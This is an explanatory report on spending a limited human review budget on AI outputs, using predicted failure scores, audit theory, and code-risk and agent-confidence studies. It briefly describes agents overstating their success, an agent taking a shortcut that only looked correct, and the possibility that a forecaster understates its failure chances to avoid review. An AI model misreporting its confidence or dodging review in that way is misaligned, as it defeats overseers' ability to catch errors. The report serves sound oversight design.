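# Allocating Limited Human Oversight Using Predicted AI Failure Scores

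## What is the problem of spending a limited review budget?

In its most ordinary form, human oversight of AI means that a person checks an AI system's output and decides whether to use it, fix it or throw it away. AI systems now write code, answer questions and carry out tasks on computers faster than people can check the results. One response is to give each piece of work a score that predicts how likely it is to be wrong, and to send the pieces with the worst scores to human reviewers. The remaining problem is how to decide which pieces to review when the number of reviews is fixed. Tax authorities, safety inspectors and factory managers faced versions of this problem long before AI, and much of the useful theory comes from them.

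At Meta, the amount of code developers produced grew faster than the time available to review it. Engineers there normally submit a proposed code change to a colleague for review before it "lands", or joins the shared codebase. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, reported that over one year the number of significant lines in each change landed by a human grew by 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the increase in changes per developer to AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps using software tools. If the two figures describe the same body of work, each developer was producing about three times as many lines as a year earlier (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

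Hiring more reviewers helps only up to a point, since people hand work to AI systems largely to save human time. Passi and Singh (2026) note in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data Society, that agents lose much of their practical value if someone has to review every action. Checking an agent's work can even take longer than doing the task oneself. They describe a test in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Verifying all of it would probably have taken longer than looking up the answer.

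### Basic terms

An *output* is one piece of AI work that somebody could review, such as an answer, a code change or an agent's action. A *failure* is an output that a careful, fully informed reviewer would judge wrong or harmful. The definition uses an ideal reviewer because real ones make mistakes and can miss a faulty method when the result looks fine. Passi and Singh watched a biology laboratory test agents on recordings of fruit flies. The agents had to compute each fly's average speed with a light on and with it off, then average across the flies. One agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the final numbers passed the check. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong", which makes it a failure under this definition.

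A *failure score* is a numerical prediction, made before review, of how likely an output is to be a failure. The *review budget* is the number of outputs, or hours of work, that human reviewers can handle in a period. A *selection rule* determines which outputs people review, based on the scores and any other relevant facts. The simplest rule is to review the outputs with the highest scores first and continue in descending order until the budget runs out. This is a form of *targeted review*, in which people review outputs because their failure score or expected harm is high. In a *random audit*, people review outputs selected at random, each with a known probability that doesn't depend on its score.

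Two quantities describe how well a selection rule has done. The *capture rate* is the share of all failures that fall among the reviewed outputs. The *residual failure rate* is the share of failures among the outputs that nobody reviewed. Suppose there are N outputs, of which F are failures, and reviewers look at B outputs that include k of the failures. Then

capture rate = k / F

residual failure rate = (F − k) / (N − B)

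Meta uses a machine-learned risk score to rank code changes by how likely they are to cause an incident in live systems. Adams and colleagues illustrate its purpose with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause an incident. In the terms above, this is a capture rate of 60% at a budget of 10% of outputs.

### A running example

Suppose an AI system gives 10,000 answers a day, 200 of them wrong, and reviewers can check 500 answers a day. These numbers are invented and kept simple because later arguments reuse them. For now, assume that reviewers recognise every failure they see. Real reviewers miss some, and later sections drop this assumption.

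| Selection rule | Failures found | Capture rate | Failures left unreviewed | Residual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 answers at random | about 10 | 5% | about 190 of 9,500 | 2.0% |
| 400 highest scores | 90 | 45% | 110 of 9,600 | 1.15% |
| 500 highest scores | 100 | 50% | 100 of 9,500 | 1.05% |

Random review finds failures at the rate they occur, 2 in every 100, so the residual rate stays at 2%. Reviewing the 500 answers with the highest scores finds ten times as many failures as 500 random reviews. This cuts the residual rate only by about half, to 1.05%, which still leaves 100 wrong answers a day. Reviews also find fewer failures further down the list. The top 400 answers contain 90 failures and the next 100 contain only 10, though that is still five times what 100 random reviews would find.

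A low capture rate can result from an imperfect score or from a budget too small to cover every failure. In the invented example, the budget (500) exceeds the number of failures (200), so a perfect score would send every failure to a reviewer, and the 100 misses are due to the imperfect score. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, built a test set of 720 answers, half of them wrong, with capacity for only 144 reviews. Even perfect selection would leave 216 of the 360 wrong answers (60%) unreviewed, and ranking the answers by estimated risk left 60.5%. A better score could hardly have lowered that figure, but more reviewers could have. Reports of a capture rate should therefore include the budget and the number of failures.

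### Catching, measuring and deterring

So far the only aim considered has been to catch failures, which means finding individual wrong outputs and stopping or repairing them. People also review work to measure how many failures there are and to deter or correct whoever produces them.

Measuring the overall quality of work takes far fewer reviews than catching every error. *How the Internal Revenue Service Selects and Audits Individual Income Tax Returns* (1976), testimony by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes staff at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, who checked the quality of completed tax audits. They were meant to review enough audits to give a statistically valid measure of general quality, and GAO saw no need for them to review every one. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) covers a similar problem for firms that use AI to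 predict, for instance, how customers would answer a survey. The firm pays people for real answers on some tasks and uses those answers to correct the AI's estimates, rather than to catch particular wrong predictions. It needs several answers per task because people disagree with one another and even with their own earlier judgments.

Review deters people because they expect to be checked. Adams and colleagues note that code review encourages programmers to keep their standards high because they know that peers will examine their changes. Hampton (2005), in *Reducing administrative burdens*, a review of business inspection for the UK government, wanted every inspection scheme to keep a small random element, partly so that businesses tempted to break the law would always know that an inspector might come. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent to deterrence is correction, in which developers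 use the failures that reviewers find to retrain the system, rewrite its instructions or take it off a task.

One selection rule rarely serves all these aims best, and tax audits provide the clearest evidence. The IRS runs targeted audits to collect unpaid tax and random ones to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested whether a single programme could do both. They treated the results of random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population of taxpayers and compared rules for choosing 600 returns a year out of more than 10,000. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered $43.6 million over the period, compared with $12.7 million for random choice. But the targeted rule's estimate of average underpayment was off by 16.4% on average across repeated runs,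 compared with 1.5% for random choice.

The random estimates varied more from run to run than the targeted ones, with a standard deviation of 14.7 percentage points against 8.8, so a single random sample of this size can also mislead. A larger random sample reduces this variation predictably, but an agency that sees only the returns it targeted has no good way to learn how far off its estimate is. Rules that mixed the two approaches raised nearly as much revenue as the targeted rule with much less bias, but their estimates were noisier.

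The invented example shows the same conflict. Reviewers who take the 500 highest scores find 100 failures but learn almost nothing about the other 9,500 answers. If they applied the 20% failure rate in their own pile to the whole day's work, they would estimate 2,000 wrong answers, ten times the true number. Reviewers who take 500 answers at random find only about 10 failures, but multiplying by 20 gives an unbiased estimate of the total. That estimate is rough, because on about 19 days in 20 they would find between 4 and 16 failures, giving estimates from 80 to 320.

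A strict top-500 rule can also weaken deterrence, because a producer whose work always scores low faces no chance of review. Random selection gives every answer a 5% chance, but most randomly selected work is sound. In the tax experiment, 53.1% of randomly chosen audits led to no meaningful change in the tax owed, against 36.5% under the targeted rule. Henderson and colleagues warn that fruitless audits can seem unfair and can harm later compliance. GAO's *IRS Can Improve Its Process for Deciding Which Corporate Returns To Audit* (1979) described the IRS's difficulty in maximising revenue, treating taxpayers equally and promoting voluntary compliance with a limited staff. *Reconciling Risk Allocation and Prevalence Estimation in Public Health Using Batched Bandits* (Chugg and Ho, 2021) addresses a similar problem in public health, where officials must use one stock of tests both to find infected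 people and to measure how common the infection is.

### Two older bodies of work

By the 1970s, the IRS routinely used predicted scores to choose which US tax returns to audit. As GAO described the process in 1976, the IRS first audited a random selection of returns and used the results to build formulas that weighted different features of a return. A computer then scored every individual return, and those above a national cutoff became available for audit. A local office might order 500 returns of a certain class and receive the 500 with the highest scores in its district. Experienced staff then read the returns and set aside any that did not deserve an audit, for example because the taxpayer had attached documents that explained an unusual deduction. This system selected 69% of the returns that district offices audited in fiscal year 1975.

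This system closely resembles a modern review queue for AI answers, and the two share a weakness. GAO found the scoring effective, but observed that past evaluations had concentrated on the computer and virtually ignored the people who screened the returns it selected.

Hampton reviewed how 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities in the UK inspected businesses. Together they made more than 3 million inspections a year, but Hampton found that many did not target inspections by risk in practice. In 2002–03, local trading standards officers made 35,000 inspections of high-risk premises, covering only 60% of them, and more than 70,000 inspections of low-risk premises. Hampton recommended basing all inspections on explicit risk assessment, while keeping a small random element to test whether the assessment was right.

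The other body of work comes from manufacturing. At Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig studied how to inspect goods that arrived in large batches, or lots. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, used probability theory to decide whether a buyer should accept a whole lot, while protecting the buyer from defective material at the least inspection expense. In this method, called acceptance sampling, the inspector checks a sample and makes one decision for the whole lot, whereas the tax formulas pick out individual returns. Acceptance sampling needs no prediction about any single item, which makes it useful for AI outputs whose scores nobody yet trusts.

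### Review before release and audit afterwards

The value of a review also depends on when it happens. In review before release, the output waits until a person has looked at it, so a reviewer who spots a failure can stop it from doing harm. This delays good outputs as well as bad ones. In an audit, the output takes effect at once and a person examines it later. An audit can measure the failure rate just as well and can still lead to a correction, but it can't prevent harm that happens before the audit.

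Whether a review can wait depends on whether anyone can undo the output. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, gives high stakes and irreversibility as reasons to check an action before or while it happens. Its examples of irreversible actions include making payments, deleting data and sending messages, whereas work in a test environment is easy to reverse. A reviewer can leave a clumsy summary for the next day's audit but should check a large bank transfer before it goes through.

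Audits have the advantage that the whole record exists by the time they begin. In the fruit-fly case, the laboratory discovered the agent's shortcut only by going back through its steps after the run. Meta uses human review both before and after changes land. Some low-risk changes by engineers can land immediately and be reviewed by a person later, while approved changes from automated sources wait for a set period during which a person can still reject them. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) notes that IRS audits can also come after a refund has gone out, and that the timing changes their effect on the taxpayer, who may already have spent the money.

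Timing also restricts which selection rules are possible. In the running example, the operator can't know which 500 answers have the day's highest scores until the system has produced all 10,000. If users expect a reply within seconds, the operator has to set a cutoff score in advance and hold back every answer that exceeds it. On some days more than 500 answers will exceed the cutoff, and on others too few will to keep the reviewers busy. An audit at the end of the day can rank the full list and review exactly 500 answers, but by then users have already received all 200 wrong ones.

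## How well can AI failures be predicted?

Reviewers catch only the failures that score above the cutoff or rank high enough on the list to be reviewed. In published tests, some failure scores did worse than chance, while others placed most failures within a small share of the work. Much of this variation comes from how the score was produced and how closely the test resembled real use.

### Where failure scores come from

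The easiest way to get a failure score is to ask the model that did the work for the probability that its answer is correct, then subtract that from 100%. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) asked each model to give this probability as a whole number from 1 to 100, along with its answer and a short justification. Nothing in this procedure makes the number match how often the model is right.

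A second source is the probabilities that a language model computes as it writes. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. Averaging the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives a rough measure of how many other ways the text could have gone. Alternatively, the operator can ask the model whether its answer is correct and use the probability of the token "yes" as the confidence. Both methods need access to the token probabilities, which an outside customer may not have.

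Disagreement among repeated answers needs no such access. The operator asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and groups the answers by meaning. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. The method multiplies the computation needed for every answer, which matters for agents whose runs take many minutes.

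The operator can also have another model act as judge. Adams and colleagues describe Meta's automated code reviewer, which compares each part of a change with lists of safe and risky signals. The reviewer accepts a change only if it places every part in a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Judging another model's work instead of its own doesn't seem to make a model much less accurate. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two models to predict whether answers to exam questions were right. When shown the answers, Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B's answers better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the material.

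Finally, an organisation can train a predictor on past outputs whose outcomes it knows, as the IRS did with audited tax returns. The predictor might use the text of the output, metadata such as the number of files changed, or the model's internal activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations.

### Calibration and ranking

*Calibration* is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a predictor is well calibrated, about 10% of the outputs it scores at 10% fail. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort outputs into bins by predicted probability, find the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed failure rate, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more outputs.

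Ranking quality concerns only whether failures receive higher scores than sound outputs. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen sound output, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring averages 0.5.

The running example, with 10,000 answers, 200 failures and 500 reviews, shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a score splits the answers into a suspicious group of 500, which contains 100 failures, and a group of the remaining 9,500, which contains the other 100.

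| Score | Predicted failure rate, suspicious 500 | Predicted failure rate, other 9,500 | Total failures predicted | AUROC | Failures found in 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly calibrated, ranks well | 2% | 0.1% | about 20 | 0.73 | 100 |
| Calibrated, no ranking | 2% | 2% | 200 | 0.50 | about 10 |
| Calibrated, ranks well | 20% | 1.05% | about 200 | 0.73 | 100 |

The badly calibrated score understates the risk of failure about tenfold, but reviewers using it would check exactly the same answers as they would with the calibrated version. The score that gives every answer 2% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help reviewers choose which answers to check. Calibration error can also be misleadingly small when failures are rare. It is only 1.8 percentage points for the badly calibrated score, because nearly all answers have a low true failure rate and a low predicted one.

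Calibration is usually easier to repair than ranking. An operator can use outputs with known outcomes to fit a curve that converts each score into the failure rate seen at that score. Xiao and colleagues trained a predictor on one set of questions and tested it on another. Its AUROC of 0.896 matched that of a predictor trained on the new questions, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the other predictor. Recalibrating it with 5% of the new data reduced the error to 0.031.

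Such recalibration cannot fix a poor ranking. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that one small model's stated confidence in its household tasks ranked worse than chance (AUROC 0.293). Recalibration reduced the measured calibration error to 0.000, but only by collapsing the forecasts towards the average success rate, which left an AUROC of 0.498. An operator still needs calibrated probabilities to estimate how many failures remain, or to weigh the likelihood of a failure against its harm.

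### Capture at a fixed budget

Researchers often plot a score's performance as a *risk-coverage curve*, an idea that comes from systems that may decline to answer. For those systems, coverage is the share of questions answered, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In a review queue, coverage is the share of outputs released without review, and risk is the residual failure rate. In the running example, risk is 2% at full coverage, 1.15% at 96% coverage and 1.05% at 95%.

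This curve suits a team that has settled on an acceptable error rate and wants to know how much work can skip review. If a team instead has a fixed number of reviewers, that number determines the coverage, so only one point on the curve applies. At that point, a higher capture rate always means a lower residual failure rate.

An organisation can choose the wrong score if it relies on a summary of the whole ranking, such as the AUROC. Suppose a rival score places all 200 failures in its top 4,000 answers, spread evenly. Its AUROC is 0.81, better than the 0.73 in the table, but its top 500 answers contain only 25 failures, a quarter of what the other score finds. The rival is better at identifying the safest 6,000 answers, but that doesn't help reviewers who can read only 500. The capture rate at the organisation's actual budget is therefore a better basis for choosing a score.

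### Risky code changes at Meta and Amazon

Meta's Diff Risk Score estimates the risk that a code change, or "diff", will cause an incident. Engineers use the score as a percentile. A threshold of P5, for example, lets through only the 5% of changes with the lowest risk, so the score has to rank changes correctly but needn't give accurate probabilities. Adams and colleagues give an illustrative capture rate of 60% at a 10% budget, which is six times what random flagging would achieve.

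In an earlier test, *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) trained several models on 855,282 code changes from January 2022 to early May 2023, then tested them on 181,052 changes from July to October 2023. Only 305 of the test changes (0.17%) had caused a severe incident. The baseline was a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, that used about a dozen kinds of metadata, including the number of files changed, the author's experience and previous incidents in the same file. The newer models were language models that received each change's title, test plan and code. The engineers fine-tuned them to output a 0 or a 1 for each change and used the probability of that token as the risk score.

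| Share of changes flagged | Random choice | Logistic regression | Model trained on code | Model trained on code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 18.7% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.9% | 35.7% | 42.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 84.6% | 83.0% | 88.5% |

The cells give the share of incidents captured. The language model trained on code is clearly better than the regression at budgets of 5% and 10%, and slightly worse at 50%. Even with the best model, reviewers must check many changes that cause no incident. At 10%, it flags about 18,100 changes to capture about 129 incidents, or one in every 140. These figures are historical, and by the following year, according to Meta (2025), the score ran on a fine-tuned Llama model that used both code and metadata.

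Amazon's results look far better than Meta's. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, Kurup, Suh and colleagues (2026) studied 2,980 changes at Prime Video, 149 of which had caused incidents. Their best model flagged about 127 changes, or 4% of the total. About 117 of those were harmful, which is 92.6% of the flagged changes and 78.8% of all the harmful ones. When flagging a similar share of changes, Meta's best 2024 model caught about a quarter of the harmful ones.

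Most of that gap probably comes from the way the two companies ran their tests. Meta's engineers trained on older changes and tested on newer ones, which is how anyone would have to use the score. Kurup and colleagues used cross-validation. They divided the changes into ten parts and predicted each part from the other nine, so the model could learn from changes made after those it was predicting. They leave a test in time order for future work. Their sample of harmful changes is also small and comes from the 40 software packages with the most incident-linked changes, so the model may have partly learned to recognise those packages.

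The Amazon study is more convincing about which information helps, since its comparisons all use the same data. The complexity of the code predicted incidents much better than the number of lines added or deleted. A language model asked directly whether a change was harmful did poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, caught almost as many harmful changes as the trained predictor, but only by flagging about 740 changes, a quarter of the total. It did better than its predecessor, so a current model might narrow the gap further.

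### Confidence that models state about themselves

Choi and colleagues tested models' stated confidence on multiple-choice questions. They gave ten models 8,000 text questions from MMLU-Pro and eight models 1,000 questions with images from MMMU-Pro. The eight ranged from GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 to smaller open models such as Llama 4 Scout, and all were overconfident on average. Their accuracy ran from 27.2% to 63.5%, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy reached 59.6 percentage points. Even Claude Sonnet 5 overstated its accuracy by 10.1 points.

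On the text questions, answers with higher confidence were still usually more accurate, so the confidence scores were somewhat useful for ranking. Choi and colleagues use them to divide answers into groups before random sampling, which works even if the scores aren't calibrated. Bunching is a harder problem for a review queue. If thousands of answers share the same high confidence, reviewers can't use the score to decide which of them to check first.

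Agents are overconfident too. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) covers 100 programming tasks that required changes across several files. After the work was done, the models estimated the probability that it had succeeded. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, compared with an actual success rate of 35%. Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 77%, compared with 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5's averaged 61%, compared with 27%. Gemini's estimates before starting averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank the tasks. The agents were 5.5 times as likely to predict success confidently on a failing task as to doubt a successful one. For a review queue, this is the more harmful error because it moves failing work to the bottom of the list. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks, with calibration errors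 from 0.24 to 0.66.

The models in these tests had no incentive to report a particular score, but a forecaster that benefits from avoiding review might deliberately understate the chance of failure.

### Predicting failure during an agent's run

An operator can ask an agent for a new forecast of its success at each step of a task. Lin and colleagues did this with several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 300 questions that required combining facts from different articles. Gemini succeeded on 71.7% of them, but its forecasts were too high at every step. The excess averaged 24.5 percentage points early in a run and 60.8 points late, though only 13 forecasts fell in the late group. The other models also became more overconfident as their runs went on.

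In longer household tasks, where agents had up to 50 steps, the number of steps taken so far ranked runs better than the agents' own forecasts, because successful runs ended early and failing ones continued towards the limit. On Gemini's short runs, the step count ranked no better than chance and the stated forecast did better. An operator therefore has to test both signals on its own tasks.

Run length is even more useful in an audit, after the run has ended. On the article questions, another model, Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 77% of the runs that took three steps but only 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. Lin and colleagues rightly exclude final length from comparisons of live monitors because it isn't known until the run ends, but an auditor choosing among finished runs can use it.

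Training improves an agent's forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, worked with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in two simulated worlds and an online shop. For each step, the training procedure compared the agent's stated confidence c with the outcome of the whole run, Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and gave a reward of

1 − (c − Y)²

On average, this reward is highest when the agent's stated confidence, c, equals its true chance of success. Training raised the AUROC from between 0.46 and 0.58 to between 0.68 and 0.85 across the three settings. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the output scored between 0.79 and 0.86, and beat the trained agent in two of the three settings. After Hathidara removed the effect of those two factors, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, so the agent had learned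 more than those factors could explain. Further tests in one of the simulated worlds showed that it had mainly learned to recognise, from the first step, which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Such a forecast is best suited to sending whole tasks to people before the agent begins.

### New models and new tasks

Organisations replace their models often, and a predictor trained on the old version's failures may not suit the new one. The best evidence is fairly encouraging. Xiao and colleagues trained one predictor on the records of eight models, then applied it to two models that were not in its training data. Its AUROC was 0.876 for Phi-3-mini and 0.877 for Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.853 and 0.876 for predictors trained on those models' own records. Calibration also held up, with errors below 0.03, though it did not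 when predictors were applied to new questions.

Many of the same questions seem to be hard for different models, which would explain why changing the model hurt prediction less than changing the task. But these were factual questions, where the predictor could partly check the answers against its own knowledge. Failures would be harder to predict for a new model working on material beyond the predictor's knowledge. In code review, Abreu and colleagues found that their best model also worked in a different part of Meta, where it captured 39.4% of incidents at a 10% budget. They still warn that its performance may decline over time and that it may need periodic retraining.

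### Failures that scores miss

Failure scores are least reliable on confident errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) asked models the same question 15 more times and looked for wrong answers that kept the same meaning every time. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between attempts. On the repeated errors, its AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54, about chance or below, because the method treats agreement as a sign of correctness. Larger models made fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the repeated ones, so the share of errors this method can't detect grows as models improve.

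Other methods also lost accuracy on repeated errors, though probes trained on the same kind of question still reached 0.75 to 0.86. Adding a probe on another model's activations raised this to 0.81 to 0.93. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did. These results are a good reason to take the score from a different model family than the one that produced the output.

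Confident errors also occur partway through an agent's run. In the household tasks, Qwen3.5-9B made its first error about a third of the way through on average, while stating 86% confidence in that action. Of the runs with an error, 10% succeeded. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes how an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong tool, can leave an agent highly confident in a wrong result. It addresses this by predicting success from the whole run, including how confidence changed.

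New kinds of failure are hard to predict because a trained predictor learns only from recorded failures. Kurup and colleagues began with incident reports and note that some faulty changes never lead to one. When a new tool or type of request produces failures unlike those in the record, nothing in the predictor's training data leads it to score them highly. Reviewers who follow the score then rarely see these failures, so retraining on the reviewers' findings does little to correct the problem.

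Errors with a shared cause can make a capture rate fall suddenly. Suppose 80 of the 200 daily failures in the running example come from one outdated document that the AI system consults. The 80 answers will probably look alike and receive similar scores. If those scores are low, reviewers miss all 80 and the capture rate can't exceed 60%, however well the score ranks everything else. The operator couldn't foresee this drop from a capture rate measured before the document went out of date. But if a reviewer finds one of the 80 and traces it to the document, the operator can find and correct the other 79 without having each one reviewed.

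## Which outputs should be reviewed first?

Researchers often compare failure scores using the simplest selection rule: review the outputs with the highest scores first. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), for example, applies this rule to models' answers to financial questions. Reviewing the top-scoring 20% of answers caught 26–40% of the confidently wrong ones when the scores came from probes on the models' activations, compared with 7–25% when the scores were based only on the models' outputs.

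This rule prevents the most harm if all outputs take the same effort to review and all failures are equally harmful and equally likely to be repaired by review. A chatbot that answers short, similar questions may come close to meeting these conditions, but an agent that drafts emails, edits a database and pays invoices does not, because its mistakes differ widely in how much harm they do and how easily a person can fix them.

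### Ranking by the value of a review

Let p be the probability that an output is a failure, h the harm that the failure would do, r the chance that a review would prevent that harm, and c the cost of the review, usually in minutes. Without review, the expected harm is p × h. Review prevents a share r of it, so the harm prevented per minute is

review value = p × h × r / c

Reviewers should start with the output that has the highest review value and work down. If h, r and c are the same for every output, ranking by failure score gives the same order. The term r depends on whether the reviewer notices the failure and on whether anyone can still correct or block it.

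Here is an invented pair of outputs in which the less risky one should go first:

| Output | Chance of failure | Harm if wrong | Chance review prevents the harm | Review time | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summary | 40% | $50 | 50% | 10 minutes | $1 |
| Supplier payment | 5% | $2,000 | 90% | 15 minutes | $6 |

The payment comes first because a minute spent reviewing it prevents six times as much harm, even though the summary is eight times as likely to be wrong. The payment would stay first as long as an error in it cost more than about $333, so the operator needs only a rough estimate of the harm to get this order right.

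The operator multiplies the failure score by other quantities, so the scores must at least be proportional to the true probabilities of failure. Calibration therefore affects which outputs people review, which it would not do if outputs were ranked by failure score alone.

Working down the list in this way is a greedy solution to the knapsack problem, which is to choose items with the most total value without exceeding a weight limit. Here the items are reviews, their weights are the minutes they take, and the limit is the review budget. The greedy solution is optimal if every review takes the same time, but if times differ, it can choose badly near the end of the budget. Suppose reviewers have 60 minutes left. Reviewing one output would take 10 minutes and save $20, and reviewing another would take all 60 and save $100. The greedy method picks the first because it saves more per minute,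 which leaves too little time for the second. The loss is always smaller than the value of the first review that no longer fits, so it hardly matters when a team does hundreds of short reviews a day.

### Whether a reviewer can repair the error

Park and colleagues tested how much the extra terms change the result. They took facts from two public datasets, one on financial reports and one on scientific claims, and planted five kinds of error in the answers. They compared two queues that used the same risk score. One ranked answers by risk alone. The other multiplied the risk by the repairability and severity assumed for the kind of error predicted in each answer. Every review had the same cost.

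With 20% of the answers reviewed, the risk and review-value queues left almost the same share of wrong answers unreviewed (0.605 and 0.600), because both caught as many as the small budget allowed, or nearly as many. They differed more in post-repair residual exposure, the share of wrong answers left after repair. A wrong answer counts as repaired only if it was reviewed and a fixed rule could derive the correction from the source data. This share was 0.881 for the risk queue and 0.716 for the review-value queue, so they contained about 43 and 102 repairable errors, respectively, out of 360 wrong answers. The review-value queue also did better on this measure at budgets of 5%, 10% and 40%.

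Park and colleagues chose the repairability values themselves. Each value is the product of two judgments, scored from 0 to 1, of how clearly the source contains the right answer and how clearly it points to a single correction.

| Kind of error | Assumed repairability | Assumed severity | Errors the fixed rule could repair | Share left unreviewed by the review-value queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
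| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 60 of 60 | 7% |
| Reversed direction (such as a rise called a fall) | 0.81 | 1 | 60 of 60 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 32 of 60 | 78% |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0 of 120 | 63% |
| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0 of 60 | 100% |

No human reviewers took part, so the experiment can't show how often people would fix these errors. The improvement is partly built in, because the kind of error determines the assumed repairability and largely determines whether the fixed rule can repair it. The result also depends on the chosen values. When Park and colleagues raised both underlying judgments by 0.2, the advantage disappeared (0.888 for review value against 0.881 for risk).

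A more serious problem is that the review-value queue left 66.8% of the severity-weighted wrongness unreviewed, compared with 54.9% for the risk queue. That makes sense if reviewers can help only by correcting answers. But they can often withhold a bad answer without knowing the right one, for example by blocking a suspicious bank transfer. Where reviewers can do this, the risk queue would have prevented more harm in this test. An operator should therefore set r according to what its reviewers are allowed to do.

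### Whether review would change the decision

A reviewer who knows more than the AI still adds nothing if the review cannot change the action taken. Suppose a clinic treats every patient whose chance of disease is above 1 in 6. An AI system estimates one patient's chance at 60%, and a radiologist who saw no disease would lower that to 30%, so the clinic would still treat the patient. The AI estimates another patient's chance at 20%, and the same finding would lower it to 8%, so the clinic would no longer treat. Only the second patient's review can change the decision, even though the first patient's estimate would move further.

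Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, turn this idea into a score called boundary regret. For each reading the radiologist might give, they take the expected reward of the best action after that reading and subtract the expected reward of keeping the AI's original action. The score is the average of these differences, weighted by the probability of each reading. In the example, suppose correctly treating a patient earns 5 points and correctly not treating one earns 1. At an 8% chance of disease, not treating earns 0.92 points on average and treating earns 0.40, a difference of 0.52. If the radiologist has a 60% chance of seeing no disease in the second patient, that patient's score is 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.31. The first patient's score is 0.

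Shah and colleagues tested the score on 500 chest X-rays, using an AI classifier and existing readings by five radiologists for five conditions. For each radiologist, they treated the majority view of the other four as the correct answer. The table shows how many more correct decisions per 100 cases each policy produced than no review, with both kinds of correct decision weighted equally.

| Share of cases reviewed | Boundary regret | Closest to the decision threshold | Residual expertise | Learned deferral | Random |
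|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 8.8 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 16.4 | 14.4 | 9.2 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| 50% | 33.3 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 20.2 |

The residual expertise policy picks cases where the radiologist is expected to add the most information to the AI's prediction, whether or not the decision would change. Learned deferral uses a classifier trained to recognise cases where the radiologist's reading improves the decision. Picking the cases where the AI is most uncertain gave the same results as picking those closest to the threshold, because both policies choose cases with predicted probabilities near 50%.

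Boundary regret did best at every budget, but its lead was modest. The next-best method, a version of learned deferral that used a small decision tree, gained 4.0, 8.0, 15.2 and 32.5 correct decisions at the four budgets. The classifier was also weak, which left many wrong decisions to correct, and reviewing a random half of the cases raised accuracy by 20 percentage points.

The advantage shrank when the rewards changed. When correctly detecting disease was worth five times as much as a correct all-clear, boundary regret gained 0.051, 0.100, 0.191 and 0.411 points per case at the four budgets, while choosing cases near the threshold gained 0.049, 0.097, 0.189 and 0.416. With the rewards reversed, neither policy gained more than about 0.003. In that setting, 97.4% of the cases where the AI and the radiologist disagreed most had a score of zero, which makes disagreement a poor reason for review.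 An operator also has to set the rewards correctly, because rankings based on equal rewards and on the fivefold reward for detection selected no cases in common at budgets of up to 20%.

These figures describe potential value because each action came from a formula that combined the reading with the AI's estimate. A clinic would gain less if its staff ignored the readings or weighed them badly.

### When the benefit of review is hard to estimate

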